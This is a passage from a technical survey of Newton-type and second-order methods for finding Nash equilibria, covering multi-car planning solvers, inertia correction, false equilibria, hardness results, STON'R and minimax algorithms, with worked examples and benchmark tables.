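In a larger test, ten players each chose feedback gains for one input of a shared linear system, with 100 gains in all. Levenberg-Marquardt, a general-purpose solver, took six iterations and 6.05 seconds. A method built on the Riccati equations of linear control reached the same solution in seven iterations and 0.11 seconds.

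NashOpt does not verify second-order conditions, so it needs its best-response check to catch false equilibria. For example, suppose we limit both variables in Example 2 to between −1 and 1. The origin is then the only KKT point, so a solver that reaches zero residual must return it. With y fixed at 0, x's best response is 1 or −1, which lowers its cost from 0 to −½, so the check rejects the origin. But the optimiser that computes the best response must not start at the candidate point. The slope there is zero, so a gradient-based optimiser would stop immediately and appear to confirm the equilibrium.

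### Planning for several cars

Cars that are merging or racing play a dynamic game with each other. Each car plans over a fixed number of time steps. Its variables are its states (position, speed and heading) and its controls (acceleration and steering) at every step. The equations of motion are equality constraints, and collision avoidance is a constraint that the cars share. A planner carries out the start of the plan and then solves the game again from the new positions, so it has only a fraction of a second to solve each game.

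Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, describe three earlier solvers:

- iLQGames (2020) repeatedly approximates the game by one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It solves the approximation in a backward pass through the time steps and then simulates the result forward. The standard version has no constraints, so collision avoidance has to enter the costs as a penalty.
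- ALGAMES (2020) takes Newton steps on the joint conditions and handles inequalities with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a penalty with estimates of the multipliers. It was faster than iLQGames on driving benchmarks.
- RD3G (2025), by Zhang and Tsiotras themselves, treats the constraints it believes to be active as equations. It replanned 29 times a second for two autonomous race cars.

None of the three checks whether its solution is a minimum for each player. A planner may also have to stop before it converges. *Newton Methods in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* supports stopping early by proving that perturbed Newton-type methods are input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded computational errors cause only bounded errors in the result.

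### Why these solvers can factorise the matrix

In Zhang and Tsiotras's benchmarks, a game with eight cars and 20 time steps has 960 variables and 640 equations of motion. With one multiplier per equation, the Newton system has 1,600 unknowns before any collision constraint becomes active, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical neural network. Most entries of its matrix are zero because the equations of motion link each step only to the next, and the costs and collision constraints link only variables at the same step. If we order the unknowns by time, the nonzero entries lie in blocks on and next to the diagonal.

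Gaussian elimination can work through these blocks in order without creating entries that link distant steps. With T steps and b unknowns per step, it takes on the order of Tb³ operations, compared with (Tb)³ for a dense matrix of the same size. For T = 20, this reduces the number of operations by a factor of 400.

The planning solvers do not need Hessian-vector products because the problem's structure over time lets them factorise the matrix quickly. An iterative solver needs more products when the matrix is badly conditioned, as constraints and penalties often make it, but a factorisation takes the same time whatever the conditioning. The structure over time does not help with the growth in constraints as cars are added. With four possible collision constraints per pair of cars at each of 20 time steps, two cars have 80 constraints and eight have 2,240. Zhang and Tsiotras therefore expect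 their solver to suit moderate numbers of interacting cars, not large swarms.

### Sequential quadratic programming and the choice of merit function

Diao, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *A sequential linear complementarity problem method for generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, show that the players' own costs cannot serve as a merit function. In their example, the costs are x²/2 + xy and y²/2 + 2xy, and the only equilibrium is the origin, where both costs are zero. At (1, −1.5) the costs are −1 and −1.875, so a solver that required both costs to fall could never get from there to the equilibrium.

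*A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2022) instead measures the squared residual of the players' gradient conditions plus a penalty for violated constraints. Its method, DG-SQP, uses a common multiplier for all players. At each iteration, DG-SQP takes the symmetric part of the constrained counterpart of J, sets its negative eigenvalues to zero and adds ε times the identity. It then computes the step by solving one convex quadratic program.

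Without the antisymmetric part, the method no longer converges quadratically. Zhu and Borrelli prove linear convergence if the symmetric matrix starts close to the true one, which is impossible when the antisymmetric part is large. In Example 1, the method reduces to GDA with step size 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0, a full step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 10, and full steps converge only if ε exceeds 49.5. A line search can shorten the steps, but the method is then as slow as GDA.

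In tests on a 75-degree bend, DG-SQP and a Python version of ALGAMES both solved all 200 trials with a horizon of 10 steps. With 25 steps, DG-SQP solved 169 and ALGAMES 136. A follow-up paper, Zhu and Borrelli (2024), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, tested which parts of the method mattered, using 100 racing starts:

| Version | Trials that converged |
|---|---|
| Full method | 94 |
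| Sum of the players' costs as merit function | 89 |
| Line search that requires progress at every step | 35 |

The full method allows the merit function to rise for several steps before requiring it to fall, and this clearly helps. The difference in results between the two merit functions is small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test with ε = 0, no trial converged, as Example 1 would suggest. The best results came from a large initial ε that decreased slowly. All these counts are of points that satisfy the first-order conditions, so they may include points that are not local Nash equilibria.

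Diao and colleagues keep the full, nonsymmetric matrix. They linearise the joint KKT system and solve the resulting linear complementarity problem, which retains the inequalities on the multipliers. This restores local quadratic convergence. Without constraints, the step is exactly the Newton step, so this method can converge to false equilibria too.

### Certifying an equilibrium by counting signs

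Zhang and Tsiotras's 2026 solver adds a second-order test. With constraints, a player's cost may curve downward in some direction at an equilibrium, as long as the active constraints block that direction. Let Hᵢ be the Hessian of player i's cost plus its multiplier terms, in its own variables, and let the rows of Aᵢ be the gradients of its active constraints, including the equations of motion. Under strict complementarity, the sufficient condition for a strict local equilibrium is

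pᵀHᵢp > 0 for every nonzero p with Aᵢp = 0, for every player i.

Testing this directly requires a basis for the allowed directions, which is expensive to compute. Zhang and Tsiotras instead use the matrix

```
Kᵢ = | Hᵢ   Aᵢᵀ |
     | Aᵢ   0   |
```

If player i has d variables and t independent active constraints, the condition holds exactly when Kᵢ has d positive eigenvalues, t negative ones and none equal to zero. These three counts are the inertia of the matrix.

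The solver counts the positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of Kᵢ without computing them. It factorises Kᵢ as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal. By Sylvester's law of inertia, D has the same number of positive, negative and zero diagonal entries as Kᵢ has eigenvalues of each kind.

| Active constraint | Diagonal of D | Positive, negative, zero | Result (2, 1, 0 needed) |
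|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 2, −2, ½ | 2, 1, 0 | Passes |
| u = 0 | 2, −2, −½ | 1, 2, 0 | Fails |

The first constraint blocks the downward direction, while the second leaves it open. The count is exact apart from rounding error, so it can confirm an equilibrium, whereas the Lanczos estimates described earlier can only reliably rule one out. A point can fail the test and still be an equilibrium if the curvature in some allowed direction is zero.

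### The inertia correction

The solver also runs the test during the search. If player i fails the test, the solver replaces Hᵢ with Hᵢ + εᵢI, where εᵢ is close to the smallest shift that gives the right inertia. It then takes a Newton step on the joint system with the shifted blocks. A log barrier on the inactive collision constraints keeps the iterates away from their boundaries.

A binary search finds the shift. Each trial needs a new numerical factorisation, but the solver can reuse its analysis of the pattern of nonzero entries, which stays the same. Locating the shift to within 0.01 in an interval of length 100 takes at most 14 factorisations. The common alternative multiplies the shift by 10 until the test passes, which can make the shift almost ten times larger than necessary. With a very large shift, the step is close to a short gradient step.

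A minimal shift leaves the shifted curvature close to zero, which can make steps too long. For example, if a player without constraints or coupling has curvature −1 and slope 0.1, a shift of 1.01 gives a curvature of 0.01 and a step of length 10. The published algorithm has no line search to shorten such steps.

Near an equilibrium that satisfies the sufficient condition, every player passes the test, so all shifts are zero and the method reduces to Newton's method. Zhang and Tsiotras prove that the method converges quadratically there if the Jacobian of the joint system is invertible and Lipschitz, the active constraints stay the same, and strict complementarity holds.

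But the invertibility assumption conflicts with the result of Facchinei and colleagues. Zhang and Tsiotras give each car its own multiplier for each collision constraint, so the Jacobian is singular when such a constraint is active for two cars. Their theorem therefore covers equilibria where the cars keep more than the minimum distance, but not those where the constraint forces them apart. Their paper does not discuss the latter case or explain how the solver handles the singular system.

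### Which false equilibria the correction rejects

Zhang and Tsiotras also prove that the corrected update moves away from some false equilibria. Suppose player i has an allowed direction with curvature ν < 0, and the players do not affect each other at all. A step that takes a fraction α of the corrected Newton step multiplies a small error in that direction by

1 − αν/(ν + εᵢ).

The shift makes ν + εᵢ positive, so this factor is greater than 1 and the error grows. By continuity, the point still repels when the coupling between players is weak enough. The theorem gives no threshold for this coupling, and Zhang and Tsiotras note that strong coupling can change the outcome.

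The objective −ax²/2 + bxy − dy²/2, with a and d positive, shows where the limit lies in a simple case. Player x is at a maximum of its own cost at the origin, so the origin is a false equilibrium. A full corrected step with shift ε > a multiplies the error by

dε/(d(ε − a) + b²),

which is greater than 1 only if b² < ad. When b² < ad, the determinant of J is negative and the origin repels GDA as well. So in this family the correction rejects no false equilibrium that GDA would accept. In Example 2, a = 1, b = 3 and d = 3, and with a shift just above 1 each step reduces the error to a third. From (1, 0), the iterates go to (⅓, ⅓), then (1/9, 1/9), and so on to the false equilibrium.

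The correction does improve on the plain Newton method, which is attracted to the cubic game's false equilibrium at (−101, −1010), where a = 201, b = 10 and d = 1. Each corrected step doubles the error when the shift is just above 201, but increases it by only 11% when the shift is 1,000, so a near-minimal shift also helps the solver leave the false equilibrium faster.

The weak-coupling condition fails for cars when a collision constraint between them is active. The constraint depends on the difference between the two cars' positions, so its derivatives with respect to each position are equally large, and the coupling cannot be small. The theorem is therefore most relevant to cars that interact only through weak terms in their costs.

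In theory, local symplectic surgery and Double Follow-the-Ridge reject more false equilibria. Zhang and Tsiotras argue that these methods are too slow for real-time planning because they were not designed for the sparse structure of constrained planning problems. But without constraints, a step of Double Follow-the-Ridge takes one linear solve with J, which could use a sparse factorisation. Extending the method's guarantee to active constraints would be harder.

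### Tests with two to eight cars

The simulations covered highway merging and an intersection without traffic lights, with 100 random starts for each number of cars from two to eight. Without the correction, Newton's method often converged to points that failed the second-order test, and did so more often as the number of cars grew. The correction significantly raised the share of converged solutions that passed the test.

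In the merging game, Zhang and Tsiotras then allowed the corrected solver up to ten random initial guesses and kept the first solution that passed the test. It found a certified solution in 100% of cases with two to seven cars and 98% with eight. Much of this success may come from the restarts. If each guess had an independent one-in-three chance of success, at least one of ten guesses would succeed 98% of the time. The uncorrected solver did not get the same restarts, so it is unclear how much the correction would add if both solvers could test their answers and try again.

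With or without the correction, the solver was faster on a single processor core than ALGAMES and iLQGames for every number of cars tested. The correction added a modest amount of time in the merging game and almost none at the intersection. The solver usually reached fast final convergence in fewer iterations with near-minimal shifts than with shifts that grew by factors of 10.

Zhang and Tsiotras also raced four miniature cars on a narrow track. The solver planned 20 steps ahead and typically took less than 130 milliseconds per plan. Separate controllers, updating 100 times a second, steered each car along its planned path. The cars overtook each other and drove side by side without colliding.

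## 2021 to 2026: reaching the region where fast convergence begins

The fast rates in the earlier sections hold only near a solution, and they do not help a solver get there. Consider the zero-sum game

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x² + 2x − y²/2.

The game's only critical point is a strict local Nash equilibrium near (−1.77, 0), and Newton's method converges to it quadratically from nearby. But from (0, 0), Newton's method steps to (1, 0) and then back to (0, 0). Iterates from nearby starting points, such as (0.1, 0), also converge to this cycle. A line search on the merit function breaks the cycle, but from x = 1 the next iterates are x = 0.75, 0.84 and 0.81, which approach a local minimum of the merit function that is not a critical point of the game.

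A faster method can also have a smaller region of convergence. In *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022) ran several methods on an objective close to −xy − y²/20 near its equilibrium at the origin. Follow-the-Ridge converged there faster than GDA or extragradient, a first-order method that takes a trial step before each real one. But it had to start closer to the equilibrium than either of them did. From further away, it ended at a corner of the allowed square that was not an equilibrium.

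### Hardness results apply to every method

A local Nash equilibrium may not exist, as in Example 2, so complexity theorists study a weaker condition. A point is an (ε, δ)-local min-max equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by moving its own variables a distance of at most δ. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant Λ and δ ≤ √(2ε/Λ), such a point always exists on a compact convex set.

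Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding one is PPAD-hard when the constraints couple the players' choices. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, which a solver can find by following a path through an exponentially large graph. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest of them. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) lists two extensions from the same year. Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed the need for coupled constraints, and Bernasconi and colleagues showed that the problem is hard even for quadratic objectives on a box.

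These results concern the difficulty of the problem itself, so they also apply to second-order methods. If a Newton-type method always finished in polynomially many steps, each taking polynomial time, it would solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. However, these are worst-case results and do not imply that a typical game is hard to solve.

The relaxed goal also allows negative curvature. At a critical point, a player who moves a distance δ gains at most Λδ²/2, which is at most ε. The false equilibrium of Example 2 therefore qualifies, and the problem is hard even without checking the own-player Hessians.

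### Convergence to sets without critical points

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021) proved that, in some games, broad classes of stochastic-approximation schemes, which take small and possibly noisy steps, can converge to sets that contain no critical point. The simplest such set is a limit cycle. According to Daskalakis and colleagues, the result covers methods that use function values, gradients or second derivatives. The Newton cycle above is a similar failure of a method that takes full steps.

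Letcher (2021) constructed zero-sum games in which reasonable learning algorithms must either diverge or cycle. Any method that rejects false equilibria must also diverge or cycle in Example 2, which has no equilibrium to converge to.

### A topological barrier

Soleymani and colleagues ask whether a learning rule could reach the whole set of first-order Nash equilibria reliably. At such a point, no player can gain to first order by an allowed move. Without constraints, these are simply the critical points. The theorem concerns updates with four properties:

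- The players' choices stay in a compact set that can shrink continuously to a point, such as a box.
- The update is continuous and deterministic, though it may change over time.
- It leaves every first-order equilibrium where it is.
- For every neighbourhood of the set of first-order equilibria, however thin, some fixed number of steps brings all starting points into it.

No such update exists if the set of first-order equilibria has a hole, like the one inside a loop (formally, if its Čech cohomology is nonzero in some positive degree). Suppose, for example, that the equilibria form a loop. After enough steps, the update has mapped the whole box into a thin ring around the loop without moving the loop. Within the box, we can shrink the loop to a point. Applying the same steps to every stage of that shrinking would shrink the loop to a point inside the ring, which is impossible.

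In the main example, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1 maximises φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖², where φ(x) = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂, and player 2 minimises it. At every first-order equilibrium x = y, and this shared point lies either on a loop of six edges of the cube or at the cube's centre. The barrier remains under small changes to the game if the target is a set of approximate equilibria.

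For this game, a simpler argument gives the same conclusion. A continuous update maps the connected box to a connected set, which cannot be split between two separate neighbourhoods, one around the loop and one around the centre. The same argument applies to gradient descent on the single-player cost (x² − 1)²/4, which has critical points at −1, 0 and 1. With short steps, gradient descent converges to one of these points from every start in a suitable interval, but it can take arbitrarily long to move away from 0 if it starts close by. The theorem therefore rules out a single time limit for all starts, and hence stable attraction to the whole set, but still allows convergence from every start.

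This game has no local Nash equilibria, so the theorem also does not show that they are hard to reach. At each point of the loop, player 1 gains s²/2 by moving a distance s along an edge while player 2 stays put, and the same move benefits player 1 at the centre.

The proof by Soleymani and colleagues applies to any second-order update with the four properties, because it does not depend on the order of the derivatives in the update, although they do not discuss Newton's method. It does not cover random restarts, a line search that jumps between step lengths, or an undamped Newton step that becomes unbounded where J is singular.

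### STON'R follows a path from a corner

STON'R (STay-ON-the-Ridge) avoids the barrier because it starts at one prescribed corner of a box and ends at one solution. It handles the variables one at a time. A variable counts as satisfied if the cost of the player who controls it has zero slope in that variable, or if the variable is at a limit and the player could gain only by moving it past that limit. When every variable is satisfied, the point is a first-order equilibrium.

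1. Start with every variable at its lower limit, and take the first variable as the current one.
2. Move the current variable. Hold the earlier variables that are at a limit, and adjust the other earlier ones so that their slopes stay zero. This gives one linear equation for each adjusted variable, with second derivatives as coefficients. The equations leave a single line of possible movement, and the sign of a determinant selects the direction along it.
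3. If the current variable becomes satisfied, go on to the next one. If an adjusted variable reaches a limit, hold it there. If the slope for a held variable falls to zero, start adjusting that variable. If the current variable reaches a limit without being satisfied, return to the previous one.

The number of satisfied variables can fall along the path, so the usual proof, which shows that some quantity improves at every step, does not work. Daskalakis and colleagues instead show that a stage can begin at only finitely many points, each with at most one successor and one predecessor. The path cannot return to the starting corner, which has no predecessor, or to any other point it has visited, which would then have two. Since it never repeats a point, the path must end, and it can end only at a solution.

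The proof assumes that J and its relevant diagonal blocks stay safely invertible wherever the corresponding slopes are zero. It also assumes that two moving variables never reach their limits at the same time, and that the path does not run along a limit when it touches one. The theorem bounds the total time, but the hardness results suggest that the path can be extremely long in large games.

Example 2 satisfies these assumptions if we limit x to between −1 and 1 and y to between −2 and 2. From (−1, −2), STON'R first increases x to its limit, at (1, −2), and then increases y until the slope of x's cost falls to zero, at (1, ⅓). It then follows the line x = 3y, on which that slope stays zero, and stops at the origin, where the slope of y's cost is also zero. The origin is the false equilibrium and the only first-order equilibrium in the box.

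The same happened in one of the published tests. On the function

(4x² − (y − 3x + x³/20)² − y⁴/10) exp(−(x² + y²)/100),

GDA and extragradient entered the same limit cycle from every starting point except the origin, while STON'R went almost directly to the origin. But the curvature of x's cost with respect to x is −10 there, so x is at a local maximum of its own cost and the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium.

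*STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* extends the guarantee to any number of players with different costs. The algorithm needs no change because the original proof uses only the stacked gradients, not the zero-sum structure. In seven small examples with up to six players, reported solution times ranged from 2 to 93 milliseconds. Many of the solutions were local Nash equilibria, but one, at (0, 0.497) in a two-player zero-sum game, was not. The paper says the method is not designed to find second-order solutions and suggests using it as a preliminary step for methods that seek stronger solutions.

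It makes sense to use the method to get near a solution, because its practical version follows the path in short steps (0.001 or less in most of the tests) and stops at an approximate solution. Newton steps can then make that solution more precise, and a second-order test can check the result. The method handles variables one at a time, which would be impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters.

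### Switching from a first-order method in matrix games

In matrix games, Yang and colleagues' hybrid method begins with Predictive Regret Matching⁺, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better than the player's past choices. The Newton phase then solves an equation other than ω = 0, because probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1.

Let z stack two vectors x and y, let A be the payoff matrix, and let F(z) = (Ay, −Aᵀx) be the game gradient. Write Π for the projection onto the allowed probabilities. The equation is R(z) = 0, where

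R(z) = Π(z) − (I + γF)⁻¹(2Π(z) − z), with γ > 0.

If R(z) = 0, then Π(z) is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, any equilibrium p gives a solution z = p − γF(p) of R(z) = 0. These solutions usually lie outside the set of allowed probabilities, so the solver replaces its current point x with x − γF(x) when it switches methods.

R is piecewise linear, with kinks where an action's probability reaches zero. The semi-smooth Newton method therefore uses a generalised Jacobian G and solves

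(G + μI)d = −R(z), with μ proportional to ‖R(z)‖.

Because vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every v, this system always has a solution. Near an equilibrium, ‖R(z)‖ is at least a positive constant times the distance to the set of equilibria. Yang and colleagues use these two facts to prove that ‖R(z)‖ converges quadratically to zero, even if the equilibrium is not isolated.

The solver switches once, when the duality gap falls below a chosen threshold. The gap is the sum of what the two players could each gain by playing a best reply, so it is zero only at an equilibrium. A small gap guarantees a small ‖R(z)‖ after the shift.

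The table shows average times in seconds over ten random games with payoffs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A dash means the method did not reach the required gap within 500,000 iterations.

| Game size and method | Gap 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100, first-order | 0.041 | 0.396 | 8.45 | 27.9 | – |
| 100 × 100, hybrid | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
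| 400 × 800, first-order | 0.030 | 0.293 | 6.42 | 22.0 | – |
| 400 × 800, hybrid | 0.385 | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 4.32 |

The hybrid's speed-up at high precision varies widely with the size of the game. It reached a gap of 10⁻¹⁰ over 300 times as fast as the first-order method in the smaller games, but only five times as fast in the larger ones. In the larger games, it was 12 times slower than the first-order method at reaching 10⁻⁶. The hybrid's final phase was fast in games of both sizes, taking at most 0.03 seconds to go from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

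The right threshold is hard to predict. Switching at a gap of 0.1 worked best in the smaller games, while most of the larger ones needed about 10⁻⁵. In 400 × 800 games with normally distributed payoffs, one version of the hybrid took 5.3 seconds with a threshold of 10⁻⁵, but 35 seconds with 10⁻⁴ and 34 seconds with 10⁻⁶. A version that switched back and forth was also hard to tune. In Kuhn poker and three security games, the first-order method's last iterate converged quickly without any curvature information.

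The switching rule would be harder to apply in a non-convex game, because computing the duality gap would require finding each player's global best reply, which is a difficult optimisation problem.

### Global guarantees when y's problem is strongly concave

Much stronger guarantees are possible if f is strongly concave in y for every x, with curvature at most −μ in every direction. Player y then has a unique best reply to every x, so the value of f after that reply is a smooth function φ of x alone. The Hessian of φ is the total Hessian T. A solver can make steady progress by lowering φ, as in ordinary minimisation.

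Chen, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *A Homogeneous Second-Order Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Strongly Concave Minimax Problems*, alternate between the two players. Accelerated gradient ascent first brings y close to its best reply. The solver then estimates the gradient g of φ and the matrix T, and finds the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of

```
| T    g |
| gᵀ  −α |
```

where α > 0 is proportional to √ε. The corner entry guarantees an eigenvalue of at most −α, so the eigenvector provides a useful direction even where T has no negative curvature. Write the eigenvector as (u, v), where v is a single number. The step for x follows u/v, or u with a suitable sign if v is close to zero.

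Let L be a Lipschitz constant of T. As long as u/v is at least √(ε/L) long, a step of that length lowers φ by at least 5ε^(3/2)/(24√L). Since φ can fall only by a finite amount in total, the number of iterations is at most

1 + (24√L/5)(φ(x₁) − inf φ)ε^(−3/2),

where x₁ is the starting point. Once u/v is shorter, the next point is an approximate second-order stationary point of φ. The gradient there has length at most a constant times ε, and no eigenvalue of T is below minus a constant times √ε.

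For large problems, Chen and colleagues approximate the eigenvector with Lanczos iteration. With high probability, the total number of Hessian-vector products is then of order ε^(−7/4), up to logarithmic factors. Reducing ε tenfold raises the bound on iterations by a factor of about 32 and the bound on products by a factor of about 56. Near a solution, a solver therefore saves work by switching to a quadratically convergent method.

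The inner loop for y prevents this method from speeding up near a solution. Ma, Xiao and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Single-Loop Regularized Newton Method for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* that earlier second-order methods have the same limitation. Even if x converges superlinearly, first-order steps for y converge only linearly, and more slowly when y's problem is badly conditioned.

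Ma and colleagues therefore update both players together by minimising

h(x, y) = f(x, y) + (β/2)‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖².

The added term vanishes when y is the best reply, and then h equals φ. For a suitable β, h has the same first- and second-order stationary points as the original minimax problem. The exact Hessian of h contains third derivatives of f, but they are multiplied by ∇ᵧf, which tends to zero. The method replaces these terms with a damping term that shrinks as the iterates converge, so it needs only second derivatives.

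| Method | Global iterations, with κ the condition number of y's problem | Superlinear near a solution | Function that the accuracy refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Order κ^(3/2) ε^(−3/2) | No | φ |
| Ma and colleagues | Order κ^(1/2) ε^(−3/2) | Yes, under local nondegeneracy conditions | h |

The iteration counts are not directly comparable because, in the worst case, accuracy ε for h guarantees only accuracy κε for the gradient of φ and κ√ε for its curvature. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for φ would raise the second count to order κ^(7/2) ε^(−3/2), which is worse than the first. Ma and colleagues call this conversion pessimistic.

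### Why these are not guarantees of a Nash equilibrium

Strong concavity ensures that y passes its second-order test. For x, however, both methods test T instead of the Hessian P, so they have the same weakness as the leader-follower methods.

In Example 2, the only minimum of φ is at the false equilibrium, the origin. With β = 1, the origin is also the only minimum of h, because the Hessian of h has rows (8, −6) and (−6, 6) and is positive definite. Any method that finds the minimum of φ or h therefore ends at a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium.

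The search can still be useful, because every strict local Nash equilibrium is a strict local minimum of φ. A solver can use one of these methods to find a minimum and then check the smallest eigenvalue of P with Lanczos iteration. If that eigenvalue is negative, the solver has to restart elsewhere, as in the planning games, because it cannot lower φ any further from that minimum.
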